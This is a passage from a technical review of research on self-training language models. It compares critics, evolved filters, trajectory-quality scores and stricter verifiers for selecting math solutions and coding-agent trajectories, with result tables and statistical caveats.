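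Lee and Liang offer three possible reasons. The larger set may contain redundant solutions, give too much weight to questions with many accepted solutions, or include more low-quality solutions that the judge failed to reject. The third reason is the least convincing. If the eight samples are independent, the first accepted solution to a question is no more likely to be right than a later one. Keeping them all could raise the share of wrong solutions only if accepted solutions were wrong more often on questions that had many of them, and one would expect the opposite from a reasonable judge.

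The number of passes through the data may also explain part of the difference, because Lee and Liang used the same recipe for every dataset. A full run of 4,000 steps with 64 examples each processes 256,000 examples. That is at least 4.8 passes through a set with at most one solution for each of 53,125 questions. A set with all accepted solutions could hold up to 425,000 examples, so a full run might not cover it even once.

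The size of the gap is also uncertain. Most of it comes from AIME 2026, a 30-problem contest where the first-accepted model scored 69.3% and the all-accepted model about 63%. On HMMT the difference was one point. Lee and Liang trained ten other versions of the 4B model with different sample counts and filters, and all ten scored between 60.3% and 64.7% on AIME 2026. The all-accepted model's score is within that range, so the 69.3% may be partly luck.

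Even a smaller gap would matter for judging critics. If researchers had used a critic in this experiment to choose one accepted solution per question, and compared the result with keeping everything, a critic with random scores would have appeared to add 3.5 points.

### Critics that write feedback

A critic can also influence training without selecting anything. Wu and Raghunathan trained a model to write critiques of solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train a generator that revised its work in response to them. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference, so bad feedback could waste an attempt but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

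A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution on its own can often find it when it is also given a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan used this to train their critic. The teacher was the model with the reference solution in its prompt. The student was the same model without the reference, trained to match the teacher's output on criticisms the student had generated itself. Fine-tuning on criticisms generated by the teacher did not help, possibly because the student was then not trained to continue from its own text. A critic trained only to predict whether the answer was right helped very little.

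They then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued training it with the critic's feedback. Afterwards, they tested its first attempts without the critic. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that the original model had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

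A further experiment separates the effect of the trained critic from the effect of practicing revision. The scores cover both groups of problems together.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revision with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision with the trained critic's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

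Of the 7.5-point gain in first attempts, 6.1 points came without a trained critic. The trained critic helped more when it was also used at test time. Feedback changes the generator's prompt, so a solution that is very rare as a first attempt can become common as a revision. The method is therefore a form of guided exploration, and its results are weak evidence of how well the same critic would rank verified solutions.

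### Separating the critic from the rest of the recipe

Four of the studies trained on at least two of the three sets that a full comparison needs, but none trained on all three.

| Study | Keep-all rule | Unranked pick | Critic's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-STaR* | Every correct program out of 16 | None | Best eight correct programs out of 64 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Answer check, no scores | None | Combined score above a threshold |
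| Guan and colleagues | None | Two correct solutions per problem | Two top-ranked correct solutions per problem |
| Lee and Liang | Every accepted solution | First accepted solution | None |

The missing sets cannot be filled in from another row, because the studies used different generators, problems and verifiers. Lee and Liang found that the unranked pick beat keeping everything, and Guan and colleagues found that a critic beat the unranked pick. But Guan and colleagues' verified outputs had all matched a reference answer, while Lee and Liang's had only passed a check by the model that wrote them.

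A complete test would draw all three sets from the same pool of verified outputs. The set chosen without the critic's ranking should have the same number of outputs for each task as the critic's selection, not just the same total, because a score threshold also changes the mix of easy and hard tasks.

A critic gives identical programs identical scores, so if the generator writes the same program eight times, a rule that keeps the top eight may keep all eight copies. Eight programs chosen without ranking would usually be more varied. Removing duplicates before ranking avoids this difference, as long as the unranked selection draws from the same reduced pool.

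The amount of training is harder to equalize because the keep-all set is larger by design. If both runs get the same number of updates, the generator makes fewer passes through the larger set, while matching the number of passes means more updates on that set. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the result depends on this choice, and stopping each run at its best validation score would make the comparison fairer.

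## Choosing coding-agent trajectories for fine-tuning

A coding agent's trajectory records the steps it takes to fix a bug, including searching the repository, reading files, editing code, running tests and revising its work. Developers usually keep the trajectories whose final patch passes the tests. Fine-tuning then trains a model to imitate every step in those trajectories, even though the tests check only the patch.

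*Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two passing runs on the same task in Pygments, a syntax-highlighting library. In one run, the agent read the relevant code, diagnosed the fault, planned a fix and reviewed it in 36 steps. The other run took 73 steps, and the agent repeatedly had to interrupt or kill stalled commands. A pass-or-fail filter keeps both runs. If every token the agent wrote counts equally in training, the worse run may have more influence because it is longer.

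A run that fails the tests can also contain good work. An agent may write a script that reproduces the bug and diagnose it correctly, then make a small mistake in the patch. That run scores zero, the same as a run that achieved nothing.

Most studies of this problem train a model on trajectories from a different model, so they test data selection rather than self-improvement. Another model's trajectories can contain solutions that the student would never have sampled, so the limits on filtering a generator's own outputs do not apply. The comparison between selected and unselected sets from the same pool does carry over to self-training.

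*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to self-training. Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, attempted bug-fixing tasks and proposed several continuations along the way. A separate language model, the judge, picked the best continuation on four criteria, such as how much new information it would yield and whether it avoided unforced errors. The 500-example training set included only trajectories whose final patch passed the tests. The resulting model solved more evaluation tasks than one trained on trajectories selected by tests alone. However, the judge had two advantages over a critic that ranks finished trajectories. Its prompt included the correct patch, and it steered the runs while they were in progress.

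### Evolving a filter

In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro make about three attempts at each of 1,415 GitHub issues. Of the 4,286 trajectories, 41.1% passed the tests. On 90.1% of the issues, every attempt had the same outcome, so the test result could not help choose between them. If attempts had passed independently at the overall rate, only about 27% of issues would have had matching outcomes. In this pool, filtering by test result mostly selects easier issues rather than better attempts.

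Kim and colleagues ranked the attempts with a filter they built from three parts: rules written in code, a rubric that a language model scores, and a formula that combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. They had language models improve the filter over repeated rounds instead of writing it by hand.

1. **Judge.** A language model compares pairs of trajectories and decides which one a strong coding model would learn more from. It sees each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts count.
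2. **Propose.** A second, stronger model reads pairs that the current filter orders differently from the judge, along with the judge's reasons, and writes three revised filters.
3. **Test.** Each revised filter scores a fixed set of 220 other trajectories, from which the judge has already compared 5,674 pairs.
4. **Replace or keep.** A revision replaces the current filter only if it orders clearly more of those pairs correctly.

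The measure of agreement with the judge is

C = (pairs in the judge's order + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

To decide whether to replace the old filter with the new one, the program counts the pairs that only the new filter orders correctly (b) and those that only the old one does (c). It then calculates the probability that b + c fair coin flips would give at least b heads. The filter started from a single generic criterion and reached an agreement of 0.912 in twelve rounds. It then scored every trajectory in the pool, and the top 1,000 became the training set.

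The filter is not strictly a learned critic, because no step trains a model's weights, but it does the same job. It also ranks every trajectory in the pool, including those that failed. In pairs where one trajectory had passed and the other had failed, the judge chose the failed one 28.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on each set and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers have checked. They repeated the experiment with 17,220 trajectories from NVIDIA's public Nemotron v3 data.

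| Training set | DeepSeek pool | Nemotron pool |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 53.9% ± 2.0 |
| Random 1,000 | 61.7% ± 1.6 | 52.9% ± 1.3 |
| 1,000 that passed the tests | 61.9% ± 0.7 | 54.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 chosen by a simple LLM filter | 62.9% ± 1.2 | 54.8% ± 2.2 |
| Top 1,000 by the evolved filter | 64.0% ± 0.7 | 56.5% ± 1.7 |
| Full pool | 63.1% ± 1.2 | 54.0% ± 1.6 |

With the DeepSeek trajectories, most of the improvement came from the stronger model's work, since even a random set raised the score by 7.8 points. The evolved filter added another 2.3 points. With the Nemotron trajectories, random selection did not help, and the full pool left the score almost unchanged.

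The evolved filter beat the test-passing set by 2.1 points on both pools. But the test-passing set held only 1,000 of the 1,760 DeepSeek trajectories that had passed, so the filter was compared with an unranked selection of the same size, not with the rule of keeping every passing trajectory. The full pool does not represent that rule either, because more than half of its trajectories had failed.

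The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluations of one trained model, so they do not show how much the score would change if Kim and colleagues trained the model again on the same data. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each of their datasets, and the scores of models trained on the same data differed by as much as 3.7 points on a 300-task benchmark.

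Results from a second student model make luck a less likely explanation. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B on the same sets from the DeepSeek pool, without evolving the filter again. The model scored 72.3% before fine-tuning, 72.7% after training on the random set, 73.3% on the test-passing set and 74.3% on the evolved filter's set. The order was the same as for the smaller model, but the filter's lead over the test-passing set was only one point. When they trained the smaller model on 200 trajectories, the filter's lead fell to half a point, 60.3% against 59.8%.

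Kim and colleagues also examined a plausible handwritten filter with six criteria. Two of the criteria gave almost every trajectory the same score, so they barely affected the ranking. The formula for combining the scores mattered much more. Five reasonable formulas, applied to the same scores, shared only about 20 to 41 of their top 50 trajectories. A developer who uses a rubric-based critic therefore has to test the formula as well as the criteria.

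### A critic trained on code that users kept

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on real user sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided the sessions into segments, each with one user request and the agent's work in response. They measured success by code survival, the share of lines committed in a segment that remained in the final merged code.

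Only 4% of the segments had a survival label. To learn from the rest, the critic also predicted 24 features of each segment, such as whether the agent had skipped testing or misunderstood the request. A larger language model had labelled these features.

Wang and colleagues then built three training sets of 3,673 segments each and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them.

| Training set | Solved, out of 500 | Rate |
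|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Critic's top-scored segments | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code fully survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The critic's set beat the random set by eight tasks. For a model that solves about half of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two models would be 3.2 points if they had attempted separate sets of tasks. These models attempted the same tasks, which reduces the error. If two models get different results on a share d of the 500 tasks, the standard error is about √(d / 500), or 2.0 points when d is 20%.

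On that assumption, the critic's 1.6-point lead over random selection is less than one standard error. Selection by code survival leads random selection by about two standard errors and the critic by 1.3. A benchmark would need about 3,100 tasks for a 1.6-point difference to reach two standard errors, without accounting for variation between training runs.

Wang and colleagues treat the survival result as a rough upper bound on what a critic could achieve. But the survival set may also have benefited from containing only segments in which the agent wrote and committed code, since a segment gets a survival label only if it produced an identifiable commit. The other two sets came from all the segments, which also include requests for information and instructions to push existing work. Fine-tuning on a random sample of segments with any survival label, high or low, would show how much of the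 gain came from survival itself.

### Picking a finished attempt

The same critic did much better at choosing between finished attempts. Wang and colleagues collected eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the critic's top choice passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

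Averaged over all 500 tasks, the gain is

148/500 × 15.9 = 4.7 percentage points.

This agrees, apart from rounding, with another result in the paper, where the critic scores 77.8% and random choice 73.2%.

Much of the critic's gain may come from telling the two Claude models apart. On tasks with mixed outcomes, the critic beat a random choice by 14.8 points when the four attempts came from both models, but by only 3.9 points when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. On some tasks, one model may always pass and the other always fail, so a critic can succeed by recognizing the better model's style. In self-training, all the candidates come from one generator, so the smaller gains are a better estimate of how much a critic would help.

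### Critics on another model's work

A critic's preference for a certain style can also make its choices worse. Wang and colleagues trained one version to predict only code survival, without the 24 features. It beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points below it on Opus's. The full critic beat random choice on both, which suggests that the features helped it learn something more general than one model's habits.

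A critic trained only on benchmark trajectories did even worse. Choosing from all eight attempts, it picked a passing one on 45.6% of the mixed-outcome tasks, 12.3 points below a random choice. Yet its AUC, the chance that it scores a random passing trajectory above a random failing one, was 0.59, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC compares trajectories from different tasks, so a critic can do well on it by recognizing easy tasks, even if it ranks attempts at the same task badly.

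Critics can also fail on new tasks when the agent and the model stay the same. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to read a whole trajectory, write an analysis and predict whether the tests had passed. All the trajectories came from Qwen3-Coder-480B running in OpenHands. On 43,445 held-out trajectories, the critic agreed with the tests 78% of the time, compared with about 66% for always answering "pass". On tasks from one source, R2E-Gym, it agreed only 62% of the time, compared with 68% for always answering "pass". Across all sources, it predicted a pass for 36% of the failed trajectories.

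Critics that give advice seem to transfer better than critics that select training data. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small trained critic raised the SWE-bench Verified scores of six different agent models by 5.6 to 16.0 points. It commented on runs in progress, so the agent could still check the advice against the repository, whereas a selector's mistakes go straight into the training set.

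### A formula in place of a critic

Li, Liu and colleagues ranked trajectories without a language model. Their trajectory quality score, TQS, is a weighted average of seven measures, with weights they set by hand. The two with the most weight are:

- **Focus (0.30).** This compares the lowest entropy of the tool outputs, a measure of how varied their characters are, with the average over the first five outputs. If entropy starts at 4.5 bits per character and falls to 1.8, the score is 1 − 1.8/4.5, or 0.6. A fall should mean that the agent is closing in on the relevant code.
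- **Consistency (0.25).** This is the share of steps in which the agent does the kind of action it has just said it will do.

The other measures cover how the agent narrows down its files, how much it varies its tools, when it makes its first edit, how it responds to errors, and whether it shows obvious faults such as repeating a failed command. The two Pygments runs scored 0.78 and 0.42.

Li, Liu and colleagues applied the score to CoderForge-Preview, the same public collection that Hu and Chong used. They kept 38,382 passing trajectories that were short enough for training and drew sets of 1,024 with the same mix of task sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B once on each set and tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified.

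| Training set | Solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest trajectories | 24.2% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| High TQS, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

This study is a cleaner test of ranking trajectories that passed the tests than the previous two, because every set contained only such trajectories. Removing failed patches therefore cannot explain the differences, and length explains little of them. Again, there was no comparison set that kept every passing trajectory.

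If two models get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the model trained on the highest-scored trajectories leads the one trained on random trajectories by 1.4 standard errors, and leads the one trained on the lowest-scored trajectories by 2.9. The evidence that the lowest-scored trajectories are poor examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that the highest-scored ones are better than a random sample. About 64% of the lowest-scored trajectories had an obvious fault, compared with 14% of the random set.

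Another experiment suggests that single training runs are noisy. When the researchers removed the consistency measure, which made up a quarter of the score's weight, and selected a new set, the result fell to 23.0%, below both random selection and the base model. Removing the measure might reduce the score's advantage, but it is less clear why it would make the selection harmful. Preliminary tests with a 7-billion-parameter student showed no stable differences between selection methods.

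Selection seemed to affect how many steps the trained models took. The model trained on high-scoring trajectories averaged 51 steps per task, compared with 58 for the random set and 63 for the lowest-scored set. The training trajectories followed the same order, averaging 34, 41 and 53 steps. A developer who wants a more efficient agent may therefore benefit from selection even if it has little effect on accuracy.

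A score based on a run's structure, such as TQS, can still rank the wrong fix higher. On a task from mypy, a type checker for Python, the agent in one passing run traced an intermittent crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. In another passing run, the agent duplicated some lookup code without fixing the timing fault, yet that run had the higher TQS. Catching a false positive like this requires reading the code, which may be why the GPT-4o judge did slightly better. The judge would cost about $2,750 for the eligible trajectories, while the TQS formula can score all 258,134 trajectories in the collection in about three hours on one processor core.

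### More passing trajectories

If passing the tests were a good guide to training value, a set with more passing trajectories should produce a better student. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *SWE-Trail*. Their baseline set had five independent attempts by GLM-5.1 at each of 300 issues. For the second set, they collected ten attempts per issue and kept the top five. They ranked the attempts without a critic, first by valid format and then by test result, and broke ties arbitrarily.

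They also tested a different way of collecting trajectories. A program searches earlier attempts at an issue for points where they went wrong, such as when the agent edited a file and then kept reading without running any tests. When a new attempt reaches a similar point, the agent proposes several next actions without seeing the earlier attempts. The program briefly tries two of them and continues with the one that seems to make more progress.

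Each set had 1,500 trajectories, including failures. The scores are averages over three training runs of a 124-billion-parameter student.

| Training set | Passing trajectories | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 292 | 63.3% | 41.2% |
| Five selected from ten | 394 | 64.1% | 41.9% |
| Five guided attempts | 345 | 65.7% | 42.8% |
| Five selected from five independent and five guided | 413 | 66.2% | 43.1% |

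Selecting from ten attempts produced 35% more passing trajectories but raised scores on the two benchmarks by only 0.8 and 0.6 points. Guided collection produced 49 fewer passing trajectories than selecting from ten attempts, yet models fine-tuned on its trajectories scored higher on both benchmarks. The score ranges of the individual runs overlap, so this ranking is uncertain.

The selection rule could exclude only some of the failures, because only 99 of the 300 issues had a passing attempt among the ten and the rule had to keep five attempts for every issue. About 74% of the selected trajectories were failures. The experiment therefore shows the effect of moderately increasing the share of passing trajectories, but not the effect of training only on passing ones.

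In a control more relevant to critics, the program continued with one of the two tried actions at random instead of letting a language model choose. The students then scored 0.9 points lower on Multilingual and 1.2 lower on Pro. Students trained on a separate collection, which required stronger evidence before departing from the agent's default action, also scored lower than those trained on the original, by 1.8 points on Multilingual and 0.9 on Pro.

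### Random selection as a control

Research on other kinds of training data gives reason to doubt small gains from selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested published selection methods on large collections of instructions and responses, comparing the 10,000 examples each method chose with five random sets of the same size. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point.

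*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a result similar to the one for TQS, using a score based on the structure of reasoning. The researchers predicted that the 15,607 highest-scoring examples would beat a random set of the same size by more than two points. The selected set scored 69.5% and the random set 69.0%. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5%.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection did better than all but two of the methods tested, but the best method, RDS+, beat it at every dataset size. RDS+ chooses examples whose internal representations in a model resemble those of examples from the target tasks. Training on the 6% of the pool it selected worked nearly as well as training on the whole pool.

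Selection may help more with agent trajectories than with ordinary instruction data, because trajectories are long, the quality of the agent's work varies greatly, and training sets often contain only about a thousand of them. The results so far mostly support this. The evolved filter beat random selection by 1.6 to 3.6 points in four comparisons. TQS beat it by 2.8 points, the GPT-4o judge by 3.6 and the code-survival critic by 1.6. If these methods were no better than random selection, some of them should have lost.

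But researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked, and the methods that served only as baselines did less well. With 200 trajectories, Kim and colleagues' simple LLM filter beat random selection by only 0.1 points, and a rival method that trains models to improve its filter scored 0.2 points below random. The comparisons are also not independent, because the two TQS-study results share one random set, as do several of Kim and colleagues'. An unlucky draw would make every method compared with that set look better. Training separately on each of five random draws, the number Xia and colleagues used, would show how much of a two-point lead is luck.

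*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) reduces the noise by measuring how well each trained model predicts held-out trajectories instead of how many issues it solves. A set of 200 trajectories contains about 9.4 million tokens written by the agent, which gives a much steadier measurement than 500 passes and failures. This method also avoids differences in agent software, which can shift benchmark scores by ten points or more. However, the main test set consists of the top 10% of trajectories by Han's quality score. A model trained on high-scoring trajectories should predict similar ones well, whether or not it has become better at fixing bugs.

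## Making the verifier stricter instead of adding a critic

A critic helps most when the verifier has accepted many wrong outputs, so much of its apparent value may come from making up for a weak check. If so, a stricter check would do the same job without ranking. Strozzi's test with different numbers of visible examples suggests this, since the critic had less to rank when the interpreter had more examples to run.

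If this explanation is right, training on everything a strict verifier accepts should work about as well as training on the outputs a critic picks from those a weak verifier accepts. One study comes close to making that comparison, and several others measure the effect of a stricter verifier alone.

### What precision and recall do to a training set

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, treat a test suite as a classifier and judge it by two standard measures:

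precision = right outputs accepted / all outputs accepted

recall = right outputs accepted / all right outputs

Under the keep-all rule, precision is the share of the training set that is correct, and recall is the share of the generator's correct outputs that enter the training set. The earlier formula for the share of surviving outputs that are wrong assumed perfect recall. With recall r, precision is αr / (αr + (1 − α)ε), where α is again the generator's chance of being correct and ε is the share of wrong outputs that pass.

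Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are correct. A weak verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts 60% and 2%. A critic then filters the outputs the weak verifier accepted, keeping 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones.

| Selection | Right outputs kept | Wrong outputs kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
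| Weak verifier | 270 | 140 | 66% | 90% |
| Strict verifier | 180 | 14 | 93% | 60% |
| Weak verifier, then critic's threshold | 243 | 14 | 95% | 81% |

A critic with a threshold acts as a second verifier, so the same two measures apply to it. On these invented numbers, the critic performs better than the stricter verifier, but it would perform slightly worse than a strict verifier with 85% recall.

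He et al. measured how far precision falls on harder problems, where α is lower. They used programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to compare their own tests with those in TACO, an earlier collection of programming problems.

| Problem difficulty | Precision, TACO tests | Precision, new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 56% |

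On the hardest group, the TACO tests had a precision of 18% on this model's programs and 63% on GPT-4o's. A developer who measures a verifier's precision on a strong model's outputs will therefore overestimate its precision on a weak model's.

### Swapping only the verifier

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the verifier in the training loop. Their generator, Qwen3-14B, writes a complete project for Godot, an open-source game engine, from a one-paragraph brief. The lenient build check opens the project without a display and quits. It passes projects containing scripts that the engine cannot parse. The strict launch check also requires that the engine report no parsing, loading or resource errors.

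The build check accepted 887 of 888 candidates. Only 73 of those 887 passed the strict launch check, so by the strict standard the build check's precision was 8%.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 111 reference projects, then retrained it with 67 extra projects from different sources. They tested each version on 25 tasks from four types of game that it had not trained on.

| Extra training projects | Clean launches |
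|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
| 67 that passed the build check | 8.6% |
| 67 that passed the strict launch check | 13.6% |

The whole gain came from the stricter check, without a critic. Of the 67 projects chosen by the build check, 54 failed the strict one. Two more rounds with the strict check raised the launch rate to 42.2%, but the build check had only one round. The fair comparison is therefore after one round, when the launch rate was 13.6% with the strict check and 8.6% with the build check.

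This measure favors the strict check because the same check filtered the training data and graded the results. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each project implemented its brief. The number of projects that both launched and implemented the brief rose from 5.0 per 100 candidates to 7.4 after one round and 14.4 after three.

Dividing by the launch rates shows that the share of launching projects that implemented their brief fell from about 57% before self-training to 34% after three rounds. (The judge passed 19 of 25 reference projects.) So as the generator got better at passing the launch check, passing became weaker evidence that a game was finished. Finding the projects that match their brief would require another way of judging them, possibly a critic.

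### The price of a wrong example

Zhou and colleagues also measured the harm from false positives on the APPS programming problems. They built training sets of 1,300 programs that Qwen3-4B had written for the same problems, varying only the share that passed every test. The last column is that share multiplied by the gain from the cleanest set.

| Share of programs that pass | Gain on new problems (points) | Share × 7.4 |
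|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For a fixed number of examples, then, the gain was nearly proportional to precision, which gives a rough way to estimate how much a critic's selection helps. In the earlier estimate for Strozzi's string programs, the critic raised the share of correct training examples from about 60% to 75%. If the same relationship held there, the generator would improve about a quarter more with the critic's selection than with an unranked pick.

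The rule may overstate the harm from realistic false positives. The wrong programs in this experiment were ordinary failures that merely had valid syntax. In another comparison, the researchers trained only on programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all. That set had a precision of zero by the strict standard, but training on it raised accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for programs that passed every test. A wrong program that passes a decent test suite is probably closer to these near misses than to an ordinary failure.

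Wrong examples lower accuracy even when they don't replace correct ones. Training on 708 correct programs instead of 944 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which could be noise. Adding 236 wrong programs to those 708 lowered it by another 1.3 points.

### When lost recall matters

False rejections barely affected accuracy in the same study. Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs per problem and discarded three quarters of the correct ones for each problem. Accuracy changed by 0.03 points, whereas replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points.

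But that experiment kept the number of examples per problem fixed, so no problem dropped out, as some can with a real verifier. If a verifier accepts each correct output with an independent probability of 60%, a task with three correct outputs keeps at least one 94% of the time, while a task with only one keeps it 60% of the time. More sampling can make up for these losses, although Rao and colleagues warn that heavy sampling also gives very rare solutions, including false positives, a better chance of entering the training set.

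Sampling cannot help if the verifier rejects every output on a task. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests model-written verifiers for agent tasks, found that this failure causes most false rejections. In each condition of one batch, 68 to 75 of 222 verifiers rejected every test case, right or wrong, and these verifiers accounted for 93% to 95% of all false rejections. With such verifiers, about a third of the tasks would contribute nothing to training, and a critic that ranks accepted outputs couldn't recover them.

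These results apply to fine-tuning on accepted outputs. In reinforcement learning, a false rejection trains the model away from a right answer rather than just leaving it out. When Zhou and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts scored 0.70 with a clean verifier, 0.63 with a 25% rate of false acceptances, and 0.61 with a 25% rate of false rejections. High recall is not enough in reinforcement learning either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared two model-based verifiers for code, and the one with slightly higher recall but lower precision gave poorer training rewards. Each verifier had only one training run, and the trained models also differed, so precision may not explain the poorer rewards.

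### Writing harder tests

The usual way to make a code verifier stricter is to write better tests. Random inputs often fail to expose a bad algorithm. In an example from He et al., a program adds up the distance from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. It runs quickly on most random trees but far too slowly on a tree that is one long chain.

Their system asks a language model to describe plausible flawed solutions, think of cases where they would fail, and write a program that generates such inputs. Other generated programs produce random inputs and inputs for each kind of expected answer. The system then runs up to eight human-written solutions on these inputs to get the correct outputs, and keeps the results on which the solutions agree. Model fees came to about $0.23 per problem. The method mainly requires a correct solution to start from, which 68% of the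 collected problems had.

The evidence that the tests catch more wrong programs is strong, but the evidence from self-training is weaker. He et al. chose 4,989 problems on which Qwen3-4B had produced both passing and failing programs, then trained the model on one attempt per problem. They tested the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training attempts | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
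| One failing attempt per problem | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| One random attempt per problem | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| One passing attempt per problem | 36.0% | 60.0% |

All three training sets lowered the model's first-attempt accuracy, but the passing attempts lowered it least. Random attempts lowered it more than failing ones did, which is hard to explain by the quality of the attempts and suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

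The experiment also used only the new tests, so it does not show what they add over weaker ones. He and colleagues compared the two only in reinforcement learning. On the same training problems, using their tests for rewards gave a pass@1 of 39.4%, compared with 37.0% for the TACO tests, and a pass@10 of 64.8%, compared with 57.1%.

Their review of older test suites also complicates the APPS result, because they report that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. The rate may be lower on the introductory problems that Zhou and colleagues used, but even their cleanest training set probably contained some false positives. A stricter suite, or a critic trained on labels from one, might have helped more.

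### Checking the reasoning by rule

For math problems with known answers, a stricter check has to examine the derivation. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, does this with fixed rules instead of a learned critic. The method, Verified Self-Improvement, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

1. The final answer matches the reference.
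2. At least 80% of the arithmetic statements are right. A program looks for statements such as "9 × 5 = 50" and recomputes them with a computer-algebra library.
3. Named quantities stay consistent. The program flags a quantity if its value changes by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart.
4. The values are plausible. For example, a number of people cannot be negative or fractional.

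Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. In the first round, 46,836 solutions had the right answer and 30,983 passed all four checks, so the extra checks rejected 34% of the correct-answer solutions. After five rounds, accuracy on the test problems had risen from 80.5% to 91.0% with all four checks, compared with 85.8% for answer-only filtering. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the model scored 51.2% with all four checks and 46.2% with answer-only filtering, although all the training problems came from GSM8K.

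The 5.2-point lead on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about four standard errors, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. It is much less clear that the rules worked by removing bad reasoning.

These rules are crude. The arithmetic check still passes a solution with one wrong statement in five, or one with no statements that the program can read. The consistency check can reject a sound solution. For example, if a solution begins "there are 12 eggs" and five steps later says "there are 4 eggs" because someone has eaten the rest, the program flags a contradiction.

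The pass rates give another reason for doubt. Among solutions with the right answer, 84% passed the arithmetic check, 87% the consistency check and 92% the plausibility check. If failures were independent, about 67% would pass all three, and 66% did. Badly reasoned solutions should tend to fail several checks at once, which would leave a larger share passing all three. The checks may be catching unrelated kinds of error, or reacting to differences in wording.

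Zhang examined 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimated the false rejection rate at 1.8% for the model trained with all the checks, 2.8% with answer-only filtering and 3.5% with no filtering. But Zhang does not explain what these are percentages of. If they are shares of the rejected solutions, almost all the rejections were correct. If they are shares of all solutions with correct answers, up to about a fifth of the rejections could have been mistakes, because the arithmetic check rejected only 9% to 21% of those solutions at that stage.

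Output length may also matter. This model reasons at length, but Zhang limited it to 1,536 tokens when sampling training solutions and 2,048 when testing. Some of its early failures were probably solutions cut off before the answer, which would make the 80.5% baseline too low. Shorter solutions also have fewer chances to break the consistency rule, so the rules may have favored them, and training on the accepted solutions may have taught the model to finish within the limit. Comparing how often each trained model ran out of tokens would test this.

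The two training sets also differed in size. Each round made one pass through the data, so the model trained with answer-only filtering received about 50% more updates in the first round. Discarding a random 34% of the correct-answer solutions would show whether the smaller size helped by itself. All the runs used one model, so the experiment also needs to be repeated on others.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used human labels where Zhang used rules. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, they trained a critic that writes out its assessment of each step in a solution. A larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the training assessments. One filter kept an assessment if its final verdict was right, and the other required every step's verdict to match a human label. The stricter filter left 65,000 assessments instead of 128,000, but the critic trained on them was clearly better at guiding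 a search on MATH-500. This supports the idea behind Verified Self-Improvement, that a stricter check on the reasoning can be worth losing half the data, but it depended on expensive step labels and another model's outputs.

### When strict tests discard useful data

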